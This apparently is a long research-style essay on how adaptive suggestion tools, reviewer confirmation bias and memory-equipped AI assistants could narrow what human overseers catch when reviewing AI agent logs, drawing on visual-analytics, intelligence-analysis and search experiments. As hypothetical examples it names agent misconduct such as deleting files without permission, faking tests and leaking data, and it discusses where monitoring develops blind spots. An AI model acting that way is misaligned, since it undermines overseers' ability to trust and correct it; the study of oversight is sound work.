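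A lawyer starts with a written request from an opponent who has an incentive to make it broad and to complain about gaps. If the request covers five subjects, a document on any of them is relevant, even if the first 300 were all on one subject. Someone looking for any misconduct by AI agents has no such list and may not recognise a new kind when it appears.

Lawyers also work from a closed archive rather than a continuous stream, and they have a duty to keep reading. In the Irish case, they read about a fifth of the collection for a single request. An intelligence analyst may stop once the evidence seems to support an answer, well before the tool has run out of supporting documents.

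## An epidemic-tracking experiment: suggestions learned from users' clicks

Real reviewers can ignore a tool's suggestions and look elsewhere, unlike simulated ones, which read whatever it suggests. In *Guided By AI*, Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024) gave several hundred people a tool that learned from their clicks and compared what they found with what others found without it. Of the experiments so far, this one seems to come closest to testing whether an adaptive assistant narrows a reviewer's view.

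Participants saw a map of a fictional city during an epidemic, with 2,000 social media posts shown as dots. They had up to ten minutes to tag posts that mentioned illness, and were asked to keep in mind the different symptoms and affected areas. They could browse the map, hovering over a dot to open its post, or search by keyword. After a participant's third tag, the tool highlighted ten posts, and it retrained and chose a new ten after every further tag.

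Ha and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public online and analysed the sessions of 392. About 36% of the posts concerned illness in the easy task and about 9% in the hard task. Eighty-five people worked without suggestions. The other 307 saw suggestions with one of four levels of explanation: none, the tool's confidence, the word that most influenced its choice, or both (such as "flu, 87%").

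### How the tool chose ten posts

The tool first estimated how likely each post was to be relevant, using a nearest-neighbour model. It turned every post into a list of 300 numbers that reflected the meaning of its words, and found the 180 posts most similar to it. The estimate then depended on how the participant had labelled those neighbours. Nguyen and Garnett (2022), in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery*, give a formula for models of this kind:

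chance = (starting guess + neighbours labelled relevant) ÷ (1 + neighbours labelled either way)

If the starting guess is 10%, a post with no labelled neighbours stays there, and one with three tagged neighbours rises to 3.1 ÷ 4, or 77.5%. The tool counted a rejection only when a participant clicked "irrelevant suggestion", so it learned nothing when someone read a post and moved on.

The tool then used active search to choose which posts to suggest. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012), in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*, define the goal of active search as finding as many valuable items as possible with a limited number of checks. Ha and colleagues used the greedy version, which suggests the items with the highest estimates, much as continuous active learning does in legal review.

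Greedy search can be short-sighted. Suppose a reviewer has time for two logs. Log A has a 50% chance of being serious. Logs B and C come from the same agent, and there is a 40% chance that both are serious; otherwise, both are harmless. Greedy search picks A and then B, for an average of 0.9 serious logs. Starting with B is better because the reviewer can then read C if B is serious and A if it isn't, for an average of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Garnett and colleagues prove that looking further ahead can beat a more short-sighted search by any margin, however large.

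However, looking ahead doesn't necessarily lead to more variety. In a test by Nguyen and Garnett, a leading look-ahead method selected too many items from the most common and easily recognised class, because its objective counted every find equally. The epidemic tool had the same objective, so a post about a new symptom counted no more than another post about fever. After three tags on fever posts, the tool would rate similar posts at 77.5% and a post about stomach trouble with no labelled neighbours at 10%.

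### What participants found

Despite this, people with suggestions found a median of 16 distinct symptoms, compared with 14 for people without them. The effect was small. Based on the test statistic, a randomly chosen participant with suggestions would find more symptoms than a randomly chosen participant without them about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. On the hard task, the exploration of the group without suggestions leaned somewhat more towards one corner of the city than that of the group with them.

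These results count against the claim that a tool narrows its user's view whenever it learns from the user's clicks. This tool amplified each participant's selections dozens of times in a session, so the second premise held, but the third did not. After each update, the participant's next click was on a suggestion 50% of the time on the easy task and 57% on the hard one. The remaining clicks were on posts that participants had found themselves, which gave the tool outside information, as residents' reports did in the patrol model.

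The tool's settings may also have helped. On the hard task only about 180 posts concerned illness, so a fever post's 180 neighbours could have included posts about many other symptoms. A tool with smaller neighbourhoods might have suggested posts more closely related to fever. People without a tool can also narrow their search, for instance by typing "flu" into the search box.

Participants rarely accepted bad suggestions. Of the suggestions they tagged, 1.45% were irrelevant on the easy task and 2.97% on the hard one. But judging whether an agent had permission to delete a file can take much longer than the few seconds needed to see whether a post mentions illness. People also relied on suggestions more on the hard task, where the suggestions were less accurate. Overseers looking for something that appears in far fewer than 9% of their logs might rely on them even more.

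The explanations did not measurably change how often people used suggestions, how much they trusted them or how many irrelevant ones they accepted. With roughly 38 people in each of the eight assisted groups, the study could have missed a small effect. Trust was high throughout, with 71% saying they trusted the suggestions. It was not measurably related to how accurate the suggestions were.

### More symptoms or just more posts

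Participants who used more of the suggestions also found more symptoms, with a correlation of 0.31. Ha and colleagues write that using suggestions led people to a more diverse set. But participants decided how much to use the suggestions, and a diligent person might both click more of them and find more symptoms. The comparison of 16 with 14 is stronger evidence because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random.

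Even that difference may arise because the assisted group also tagged more illness posts, and people who tag more posts tend to come across more symptoms. An earlier experiment by the same research group, using a similar map and the same kind of tool, separates the number of posts tagged from the number of symptoms found a little better. It is reported in *Guided Data Discovery in Interactive Visualizations via Active Search* (Monadjemi, Ha and colleagues, 2022). The 40 assisted participants bookmarked an average of 73.4 relevant posts and the 74 unassisted participants 53.9, yet the two groups found about the same number of symptoms, 15.6 and 16.1.

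To estimate how many more symptoms the assisted group should have covered just by finding more posts, suppose each illness post mentions one of 25 symptoms. Five of them appear in 14% of the posts each, and the other 20 in 1.5% each. A random 54 illness posts would then cover 16.2 symptoms on average, close to what the unassisted group found, and a random 73 would cover 18.4. The assisted group should therefore have been about two symptoms ahead, but it was half a symptom behind. The margin of error for that difference runs from about two behind to one ahead, so the suggestions may have reduced the variety of each person's finds while increasing their number.

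Monadjemi and colleagues also ran a simulation without human users, in which each method checked 250 of 50,000 posts:

| How the method chose posts | Illness posts found | Distinct symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Those it was least sure about | 63.8 | 17.8 |
| Those most likely to be relevant (greedy active search) | 196.2 | 19.8 |

Greedy search found three times as many illness posts as the method that chose uncertain posts, but only two more symptoms. With the invented frequencies above, 196 randomly chosen illness posts would cover 24 symptoms. But if there were only slightly more than 20 symptoms in total, most of that shortfall would disappear.

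Even if each find adds less variety, a reviewer with a fixed number of hours can still cover as wide a range if the tool produces enough extra finds, but one who stops after a certain number of finds, or once a conclusion seems well supported, would cover less.

The two experiments' different instructions may explain their different results. Monadjemi and colleagues offered ten cents for every relevant post, which rewarded volume, whereas Ha and colleagues asked people to keep different symptoms in mind. They also excluded nine of the 49 people in the assisted group because they had never bookmarked a suggestion, but report that this did not affect their conclusions. About 82% of the suggestions those nine ignored were relevant, so some people evidently look beyond a tool's suggestions even when the tool is right.

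### Paying the tool for variety

To fix this, Nguyen and Garnett make each further find of the same kind worth less. In their main version, the total value of the finds of one kind is the natural logarithm of one plus their number. The first faked test is worth 0.69, while an eleventh deletion case is worth 0.087. If a log has a 77.5% chance of being that eleventh deletion case, its expected value is 0.067. A log with only a 10% chance of being the first faked test has an expected value of 0.069, so the tool shows it first.

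Rewarding variety can greatly reduce the number of finds. In a search for drug candidates of nine kinds, the method that counted every find equally found 415 in 500 checks. The method that rewarded variety found 269, but they were spread much more evenly across the kinds. In a search for research papers, rewarding variety reduced the number of finds by only about 6%. But the designers must list the kinds in advance, so the tool can't reward finding a kind of misconduct that nobody has thought of.

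### What ten minutes on a map leaves out

Everyone in both experiments knew they were looking for illness. In the experiment by Monadjemi and colleagues, unassisted people looked at about ten irrelevant posts a minute and assisted people at about five. That saved time on this task, but an overseer who doesn't yet know what misconduct looks like might notice something new in the material that such a tool lets them skip.

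Finding more symptoms also didn't lead to better conclusions. In the fictional story, a truck accident on a bridge had contaminated the air and the river, causing mostly flu-like symptoms downwind and stomach trouble downstream. *Balancing Trust and Over-Reliance in Visual Analytics* (Ottley, 2025), a set of slides for a talk on the 2024 experiment, reports that success in identifying these sources did not depend on AI assistance. For an overseer, working out what went wrong may matter more than finding more symptoms.

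The participants were not trained analysts. Ten minutes was enough for the tool to retrain many times, but it gave people little time to develop habits. Habits could matter more with newer tools designed to infer a person's intentions. *Intelligent Drill-Down* (Zheng, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that uses a person's written requests and interaction history to suggest which part of a dataset to explore next.

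A count of symptoms per person also doesn't show whether everyone missed the same ones. Elmqvist and Klokmose (2025), in *Automating the Path*, worry that guided exploration could lead all analysts down the same path, but they did not test this. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (2025) provides some evidence. It describes a study in which AI suggestions increased agreement between researchers labeling interview text, but the researchers may have been converging on the suggestions instead of interpreting the text independently.

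### Longer trials with listeners and readers

Consumer services have run longer trials. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 Spotify users for two weeks. Part of the design is close to what an oversight experiment needs, since everyone saw a list of ten podcasts in the same place and only its contents differed. One group saw podcasts chosen using each person's music history, and the other saw podcasts popular with people of the same age, sex and country.

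Personal lists increased listening by 28.9%. Among people who played at least one podcast, the variety of categories each person heard was 11.5% lower with personal lists, while variety across the whole group was 6% higher. If reviewers responded in the same way, each would see a narrower range of material, but their blind spots would overlap less. Holtz and colleagues caution that the 11.5% difference is not a causal effect, because the lists also changed who listened. The lists did not update during the trial, so the trial tested personalisation without a feedback loop.

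Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019), in *The Editor vs. The Algorithm*, found that personalised recommendations reduced the variety of news people read, compared with a human editor's choices. The trial ran at a German news outlet from December 2017 to April 2018, so experiments lasting months are feasible. But another field experiment, which Holtz and colleagues discuss, found that recommendations reduced variety across the group while leaving each person's variety unchanged or slightly higher. Reviewers also differ from news readers because they work on an assignment rather than choosing what they enjoy.

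### An experiment that would settle the matter

Both epidemic experiments compared a learning tool with no tool at all, so they can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of having good suggestions. A decisive experiment would give professional reviewers real agent logs for several weeks and randomly assign each reviewer to one of three tools that look the same and start with the same ranking. The first would learn from the reviewer's own selections, the second from those of a colleague with a different briefing, and the third would never change.

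The tool that never changes is the essential control. *Guidance Source Matters* (Narechania, Endert and Sinha, 2025) used a similar control, with seven relevant and three irrelevant suggestions fixed in advance to keep quality constant. But a fixed ranking may become less accurate than a learning one, which would make the effects of narrowing hard to distinguish from those of volume. The tool that learns from a colleague helps separate the two because it also improves with use but doesn't follow the reviewer's own expectations.

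The researchers would brief some reviewers mainly about deleted files and others mainly about faked tests, and would plant known cases of several kinds among the logs. The briefings would leave out one kind, which would first appear in the logs in the third week. The researchers could then measure coverage, both over the whole period and after reviewers had read equal numbers of logs, and how often reviewers looked beyond the suggestions. They could also give some planted logs to several reviewers to check whether people with the same kind of tool missed the same ones.

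The experiment would need many reviewers, because people differ in how they explore. Ottley (2024), in *The Dance of Logic and Unpredictability*, describes a study of 22 Navy reservists in which those who felt more in control of events covered more data in the same time. Suppose each reviewer receives 40 planted logs of the unannounced kind, and the tool's learning reduces the share they find from 55% to 45%. If reviewers' underlying success rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then by the usual formula each tool would need about 45 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be needed if everyone used all three tools in turn, but expectations formed with one tool would carry over to the next.

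If coverage fell only among reviewers whose tool learned from their own selections, the tool and the reviewer's expectations would probably be reinforcing each other. If it also fell among those whose tool learned from a colleague's selections, the learning method would be favoring familiar cases, and swapping selections between reviewers would not fix the problem.

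## Intelligence analysts and everyday searchers: looking for what one expects

Reviewers at work already have expectations, without the briefing that researchers can use to create them in an experiment. These expectations can narrow a review before any tool has learned from it. Confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes, can affect a review at several points.

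Suppose a reviewer expects agents to delete files. Biased search would lead the reviewer to open logs with delete commands first. Biased weighting would make a deletion seem more serious than an equally serious faked test, even after the reviewer had read both logs. Biased memory would make the deletions easier to recall when the reviewer wrote the next query or the final report. An adaptive assistant would learn the biased search from the reviewer's queries and clicks and the biased weighting from the reviewer's labels, but biased memory would affect it only through the reviewer's later choices.

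### Why people test what they expect

The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used goes back to a 1960 experiment by Wason, in which people saw 2, 4, 6 and proposed more sequences to find the rule. They mostly proposed sequences that fit their own guess. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might try 1, 3, 5 and be told that it fit the rule. The rule was any three ascending numbers, so this answer could not show them that their guess was wrong.

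*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) cites Klayman and Ha, who defend this habit because testing expected cases is sometimes the only way to prove a guess wrong. If the rule had been "even numbers that go up by two", the sequence 1, 3, 5 would have failed and exposed the mistake.

Reviewers who open only the logs they expect to be bad can therefore discover that their idea of misconduct is too broad, but not that it is too narrow. A reviewer who thinks every deletion is misconduct will soon find agents that had permission to delete. But if the reviewer thinks deletion is the only kind of misconduct, they can read deletion logs for a year without finding out about faked tests.

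### Army analysts and a battleship explosion

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, studied how Army intelligence analysts handled evidence they were given. Working in pairs, the analysts read a battlefield scenario, judged which of three routes the enemy would probably take, and stated their confidence. They then received three batches of 15 reports. In each batch, three reports supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

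For a pair who favoured either of those routes, the new evidence was balanced and gave no reason to become more confident. Yet confidence was generally high and tended to rise. The analysts usually recognised contrary reports as contrary but gave them less weight than supporting ones. They often rated contrary reports as neutral and sometimes took them for deliberate deception. They also looked for confirming evidence.

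A small difference in weight can produce this result. If a pair counts each supporting report as 1.5 points and each contrary one as 1, nine of each add up to 13.5 against 9, so balanced evidence seems to favour the original view.

Doubting a surprising report can be reasonable, especially in war, when the enemy may plant false ones. But an analyst who discounts reports because they contradict an initial belief, and then treats the remaining evidence as fresh support for that belief, is counting the belief twice.

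Cheikes and colleagues ran a similar test on 24 employees of a research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The experiment also appeared in a journal in 2008, with Lehner as first author. Participants considered three explanations for the 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa: the crew had rammed the powder in too hard, static electricity had ignited it, or the gun captain had planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four batches and divided 100 points among the explanations after each batch.

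The more points participants gave an explanation, the more strongly they tended to rate the next batch of evidence in its favour. The average correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Only 14 of the 984 ratings of items the researchers considered informative pointed the opposite way from the researchers' own. The bias was in how strongly people rated an item, for example giving +2 to evidence for a favoured explanation and +1 to comparable evidence for another.

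If log reviewers behave the same way, a tool that learns from severity scores would pick up more of their bias than one that learns only whether a log contains misconduct. Borderline cases would be an exception, because a small change in weight could change the label.

The correlation does not prove that earlier confidence caused the later ratings. An engineer who understands static electricity might favour that explanation from the start and be better at recognising strong evidence for it. The statistical test also treated 216 pairs of ratings as separate observations, although they came from only 24 people, so the result is less certain than it looks.

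Half the participants in the experiment rated each item as they read it, and the other half rated all 60 at the end, when memory had more chance to distort their ratings. The delay made no detectable difference among the experienced analysts, but there were only five in one group and seven in the other, so the comparison could have missed even a fairly large effect.

### Scoring evidence against rival explanations

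The participants who rated items as they went were using the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a technique that Richards Heuer of the CIA designed to counter confirmation bias. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* describes eight steps. The central one is a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence. An overseer trying to find out why a file disappeared might fill it in like this:

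| Evidence | The agent deleted it | A colleague deleted it | A scheduled clean-up deleted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent had access to the folder | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The file disappeared while the agent was switched off | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The clean-up removes only old files, and this one was new | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The analyst discards the first row because it fits every explanation, though a reviewer who suspected the agent might have counted it as support. The analyst then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, here the colleague, instead of the one with the most evidence for it. The remaining steps include checking whether the conclusion depends on a doubtful assumption and listing future observations that would change it.

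In the battleship experiment, ACH seemed to help only novices. Among people without analytic experience, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Each of the four groups had only five or seven members. The novices who used ACH also rated the evidence sooner than those who didn't, so timing may explain some of the improvement.

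A larger trial found mixed results. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation either to use ACH, after a half-day of training, or to work without it. The analysts had 14 months' experience on average. They had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, knowing the size of each tribe and how common each of 12 characteristics was among its members.

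| Measure | ACH | No ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 80% | 32% |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 12% | 52% |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own earlier scoring | 64% | 100% |
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 36% | 33% |

The 100% figure covers only the 16 untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could check. Most analysts in both groups added up the evidence for and against each tribe. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against. Four of the 20 untrained analysts whose method was clear counted only supporting evidence, so the bias that ACH is meant to correct was uncommon even without training.

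The instructions may have helped the untrained group, because they asked analysts to consider every tribe and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. The task also supplied all the hypotheses and evidence, so it could not test whether ACH reduces biased search.

The sizes of the tribes mattered a great deal. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the 12 characteristics raised the chance that the man belonged to the Conda from 30% to 46%, and the chance that he belonged to the Acanda from 5% to 8%. Both chances rose by roughly the same proportion, so the characteristics alone hardly distinguish the two tribes. The Conda are the better guess because there are six times as many of them. ACH gives no guidance on using the sizes of the groups. For an overseer, the equivalent would be knowing how common each kind of misconduct is, which is a legitimate reason to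 expect one kind more than another.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, note that several intelligence communities promote analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) although it has had little testing. In a separate trial, which used a case based on pre-war intelligence about Iraqi weapons, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office taught to intelligence staff. ACH had no statistically significant effect on how many participants showed confirmation bias. By Whitesmith's calculations, however, the trial had only about a 45% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. The possibility of deception had the most influence on participants' judgements of whether information was credible.

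Maegherman, Ask and colleagues tested how people search for evidence and found no sign of the usual bias toward confirming what they expect. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, they gave 191 law students a case with a main suspect and let them choose which questions to ask. The students chose more questions that could show the suspect's innocence than questions that could show guilt, whether or not they had learned the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). But the students who hadn't learned ACH had received general information about cognitive biases, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do without any warning.

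These trials do not show that ACH reliably reduces confirmation bias, and they suggest that the bias varies considerably with the task. Dhami and colleagues describe a study by Convertino and colleagues in which nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH. The bias also varied with the group, and was stronger when members started with similar beliefs, although the finding is tentative with so few groups.

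General training about bias may do more. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested people who assess threats such as floods and terrorism for a European government, along with master's students in related subjects. Confirmation bias scores fell in both groups after a 40-minute session that included a business case based on the Challenger space shuttle launch. Everyone received the training, though, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. The researchers also did not study participants in their ordinary work afterward.

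### Search terms that contain the answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave the analysts their evidence. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies, with 9,906 participants, of how people look for evidence themselves.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote a Google search for each. An assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated the slant of every search, for instance from health risks to health benefits. The correlation between beliefs and slant was lowest for both caffeine and crime rates, at 0.13, and highest for the economic impact of coronavirus, at 0.24. In another study, 713 people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34.

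These relationships are weak to moderate. If beliefs and slants both followed a bell curve, someone with an above-average belief would write a search with an above-average slant 54% of the time at a correlation of 0.13, and 61% of the time at 0.34, compared with 50% by chance. Most searches on the six topics had no slant, and the share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for coronavirus.

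Few people seem to slant their searches on purpose. In the food and drink study, 8% said they had written their search to confirm a belief, and excluding them lowered the correlation only from 0.34 to 0.31. Overseers also could not rely on reviewers to report their own bias. Heerma van Voss and colleagues found that both analysts and students thought they were less biased than the average person, and that this belief was unrelated to how biased they were.

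Leung and Urminsky then tested whether slanted searches affect beliefs. They randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for one side of a question, such as "Nuclear energy is good" or "Nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, beliefs differed in the direction of the assigned search, by amounts ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. In a separate test, people who saw identical results about caffeine under differently slanted search terms did not differ in their beliefs. The search results, rather than the wording of the search, therefore seem to have changed people's beliefs.

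The same thing happened with answers from ChatGPT 3.5, an early model, even though they acknowledged the other side. In a laboratory study, 52% of Dutch students who searched for the benefits of caffeine chose a caffeinated drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

Those experiments show what a fully one-sided search can do, but people's own searches are usually less slanted. Another study of 751 people better estimates the overall effect of slanted searching. Among those who used their own search terms, each one-point difference in belief before the search predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. Among those who had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks", it predicted a 0.55-point difference. Only about 0.045 of the 0.64 was attributable to the measured slant of people's search terms. Slanted searching helps existing beliefs survive, but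 most of their persistence in that study had other causes.

### Prompting people or changing the results

Leung and Urminsky also compared ways of reducing the effect. In Studies 6 and 7 they tried to change what users did or thought, and in Studies 8 and 9 they changed what users saw. The table shows beliefs about caffeine, except for Studies 8b and 9b, which measured beliefs about how thinking abilities change with age. Higher scores mean a more positive view.

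| Study | People | Change | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 130 | A second search | Earlier and final beliefs correlated at 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 431 | A question, before searching, about how the opposite search might have affected them | Benefit and risk searchers ended 1.67 points apart | 0.87 points |
| 8b | 770 | Broad results in place of those for the user's own search | Average belief 3.28 | 3.88 |
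| 9a | 193 | Broad results alternating with the user's own | Average belief 4.22 | 4.72 |
| 9b | 793 | A chatbot told to give a balanced answer | Average belief 3.40 | 3.98 |

Searching a second time did not reduce the correlation. The correlation was higher, though this could be due to chance. Asking about the opposite search nearly halved the gap between the two groups, but a clear gap remained. That prompt was unusually easy to use because the researchers had assigned the search term and its opposite was obvious. A log reviewer who has never thought of faked tests can't ask what a search for them would have found.

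Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the algorithm works better than prompting users. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly from their figures, because Study 7 measured the gap between people with opposite searches, while Studies 8 and 9 measured a shift in the average belief. Studies 8 and 9 also report beliefs only after the search. They show that broader results changed what people ended up believing, but not how far each person moved from an earlier view or whether the new view was more accurate.

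Study 8a, with 333 people, shows the direction more clearly. Those who saw broad results about caffeine ended up with views between those of people who saw only benefits and people who saw only risks. People who saw results for their own searches were about as negative as those who saw only risks.

People did not seem to mind the broader results, which they rated in Studies 8 and 9 as about as useful and relevant as results for their own searches. In a further survey, 84% of 101 people said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button. A tool that occasionally shows material outside a reviewer's usual interests may therefore meet less resistance than its designers fear. But broadening results may be harder for misconduct by AI agents, which has an unknown number of kinds, than for a topic like caffeine, which has two obvious sides to balance.

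### What an adaptive assistant would learn

The search engines and chatbots in these studies did not learn from each user, so the slant in people's choices came from the users and whatever had formed their beliefs. An adaptive assistant would start by learning from those choices.

Suppose deletion and leakage cases are equally common, and a reviewer shown equal numbers of both marks 55 deletion cases for every 45 leakage cases. If the tool keeps showing equal numbers, the split stays at 55 to 45. If it instead fills each new batch in the same proportions as the reviewer's previous marks, the second batch contains 55% deletion cases. The reviewer's preference then applies again, so deletion cases make up 60% of the marks. That share rises to 73% in the fifth batch and 88% in the tenth.

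The example assumes that the reviewer looks only at what the tool offers. In the epidemic experiment by Ha and colleagues, about half of people's next clicks were on posts they had found themselves. If half of the reviewer's marks come from their own searches, with the same slant of 55 to 45, deletion's share settles at about 60% instead of continuing to rise. Searching independently therefore prevents most of the compounding, even when the reviewer is just as biased in those searches.

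### Bias or expertise

A slant in a reviewer's choices can be justified. Someone who has monitored the same agents for a year may open deletion logs first because deletion has been the usual problem. The tool would then learn something true, just as the analysts who used the tribes' sizes were using real information.

Experience seems to reduce confirmation bias. In the battleship experiment, the correlation between confidence and later ratings was 0.23 for experienced analysts and 0.47 for the others. The risk analysts studied by Heerma van Voss and colleagues also showed less bias than the students, both in their own field and outside it. But they averaged at least 0.35 on every version of a test scored from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.45 for the students. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in a book by Whitesmith, finds no compelling evidence that confirmation bias affects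 intelligence analysis differently from other kinds of judgement.

The organisation cannot tell from click records alone whether a reviewer's preference is justified. It also needs to know what was in the logs the reviewer skipped. Suppose the 200 least promising deletion logs that the reviewer opened contain six serious cases. If 200 leakage logs drawn at random from the skipped ones contain 20, the team would have found 14 more serious cases by reading those instead. If they contain two, the reviewer was right to prefer deletion. Someone who doesn't know what the reviewer expected should label both samples, because biased weighting could make the leaks look minor to the reviewer.

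Researchers could also assign briefings at random, much as Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms. If reviewers briefed about deletion then open more deletion logs than the others, expertise cannot explain the difference.

A change in the agents' behaviour would provide another test. If leaks become more common than deletions, an expert should start looking for leaks. But a reviewer who keeps opening deletion logs may be clinging to an old belief, or may not have seen the leaks because the tool ranked them too low. To find out which, researchers would have to show every reviewer some of the new leaks and then see whether the reviewer's choices changed.

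## AI assistants with memory: narrower answers after learning a user's preferences

Click records show which log a reviewer chose, but not why. A language-model assistant can guess the reason, store the guess in a note such as "this user investigates deleted files", and apply it to later questions unrelated to deletion.

Such assistants learn from their users in two ways. With memory, the software stores facts about each reviewer and adds some of them to that reviewer's later questions, while the model stays the same. With retraining, the developer adjusts the model using the combined ratings of many users, including reviewers, which changes the answers everyone gets.

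### From a remark to a stored note

According to *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most memory systems extract facts from past conversations and store them as notes. When the user asks something new, these systems use dense retrieval to find the notes closest in meaning to the question and add them to the text the model reads before answering.

A saved preference can resemble a question without being relevant to the answer. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to fall asleep to. The system retrieves the preference because both concern audio, and the assistant may then suggest fast tracks. The researchers gave four models preferences that were irrelevant to a request and reminded them to judge whether each one applied. The models ignored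 the preference in 6% to 38% of cases, compared with 86% for people. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

Memory can also change what an assistant does. Zhang and colleagues tested whether notes about everyday traits, such as impatience, would change the settings an assistant chose when using other software for unrelated work. The failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to over 50% with it. A note that a reviewer likes quick results might similarly lead an assistant to search fewer logs.

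### Ten answers to the same question

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory narrows an assistant's answers in *MemBubble*. They built 1,000 test cases from real conversations between people and chatbots. In one case, a person prefers Python for writing a certain kind of cloud program. The test question asks for a programming language for a different purpose, and Python is one of several reasonable answers. The researchers mixed the conversation that revealed the preference with up to 50 unrelated ones and ran them all through five memory systems. Six models then answered each question ten times.

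Another model grouped together answers that would be interchangeable for the user. The researchers then calculated the entropy of the ten answers, a measure of how evenly they are spread across the groups:

entropy = −(sum over all groups of p × log₂ p)

Here p is the share of the ten answers in a given group. Entropy is 0 if all ten answers are equivalent and 3.32 if all ten differ.

Suppose a model without memory recommends Python five times, Go three times and Java twice. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 1.49. If it recommends Python eight times and Go twice with memory, the entropy falls to 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72. One of the models, GPT-6-Sol, had similar averages of 1.46 without memory and 0.67 with a memory system called mem0.

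Across all models and memory systems, entropy was 34.1% lower on average with memory than without it. All ten answers were equivalent in about 34% of cases with memory and 6% without. The number of different answers fell by only 25%, because entropy also drops when one answer becomes more dominant. The researchers kept only questions that had drawn varied answers in a test without memory, so the 34.1% applies only to questions with several good answers.

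An overseer might start a review by asking the assistant, "What kinds of misconduct should I look for in these logs?" If the assistant has noted the overseer's interest in deletion, it may suggest deletion nearly every time.

### Extracts and full histories

Tan and colleagues also gave the models the whole conversation history instead of a memory system's selection from it.

| What the model received with the question | Average change in entropy, compared with no history |
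|---|---|
| The full history | +2.4% |
| MemoryOS | −21.8% |
| Whole conversations, retrieved by similarity | −22.8% |
| MemoryBank | −39.6% |
| A-Mem | −39.9% |
| mem0 | −46.7% |

Average entropy did not fall when the assistant was given the full history, which also contained the preference. This suggests that much of the drop in entropy comes from how memory systems extract and retrieve information. Retrieving a few similar conversations without rewriting them reduced entropy by 22.8%, and three of the four systems that process conversations into stored memories reduced it by about 40% or more. A remark about Python that takes up a line or two of a long history becomes much more prominent when a system places it next to the question.

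The models given the full history may have missed the preference rather than become better at judging when it applies. The models also differed in ways the average does not show. With the full history, entropy fell from 1.37 to 1.03 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from 1.14 to 1.36 for GLM-5.3-flash.

Several remedies that a user might try did not close the gap:

- Asking the question in ten different wordings increased variety, but it did so without memory as well, and the memory systems still came out behind.
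- An instruction to give diverse responses had little effect.
- Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, brought little improvement beyond the normal level.
- More reasoning before the answer tended to reduce variety slightly.

A longer history reduced the narrowing somewhat. In a test on 200 of the cases, MemoryOS gave 1.27 fewer different answers out of ten when the history contained only the conversation with the preference, and 0.40 fewer when it also contained 100 other conversations. For mem0, the loss shrank only from 1.24 to 0.93. A reviewer who uses an assistant for many kinds of work may therefore get more varied suggestions than one who uses it only to investigate deletions.

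Entropy in this test measures how much the answers would vary if one person asked repeatedly. Differences between people could still make a team's answers more varied. If four reviewers' assistants each always repeated one answer, and no two gave the same one, each reviewer's entropy would be 0, but the four together would have an entropy of 2, higher than the 1.49 in the example without memory. Holtz and colleagues saw a similar pattern among podcast listeners, with less variety for each person and more across the group. Tan and colleagues did not test for this pattern, and reviewers with the same assignment would probably have similar notes in their assistants' memory.

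### Useful options left out

A narrower answer may be better. For example, someone who has told an assistant they are vegetarian doesn't want steak recipes. Tan and colleagues tried to avoid such cases by moving each question to a new setting, but they acknowledge that people could still disagree about whether a preference applies.

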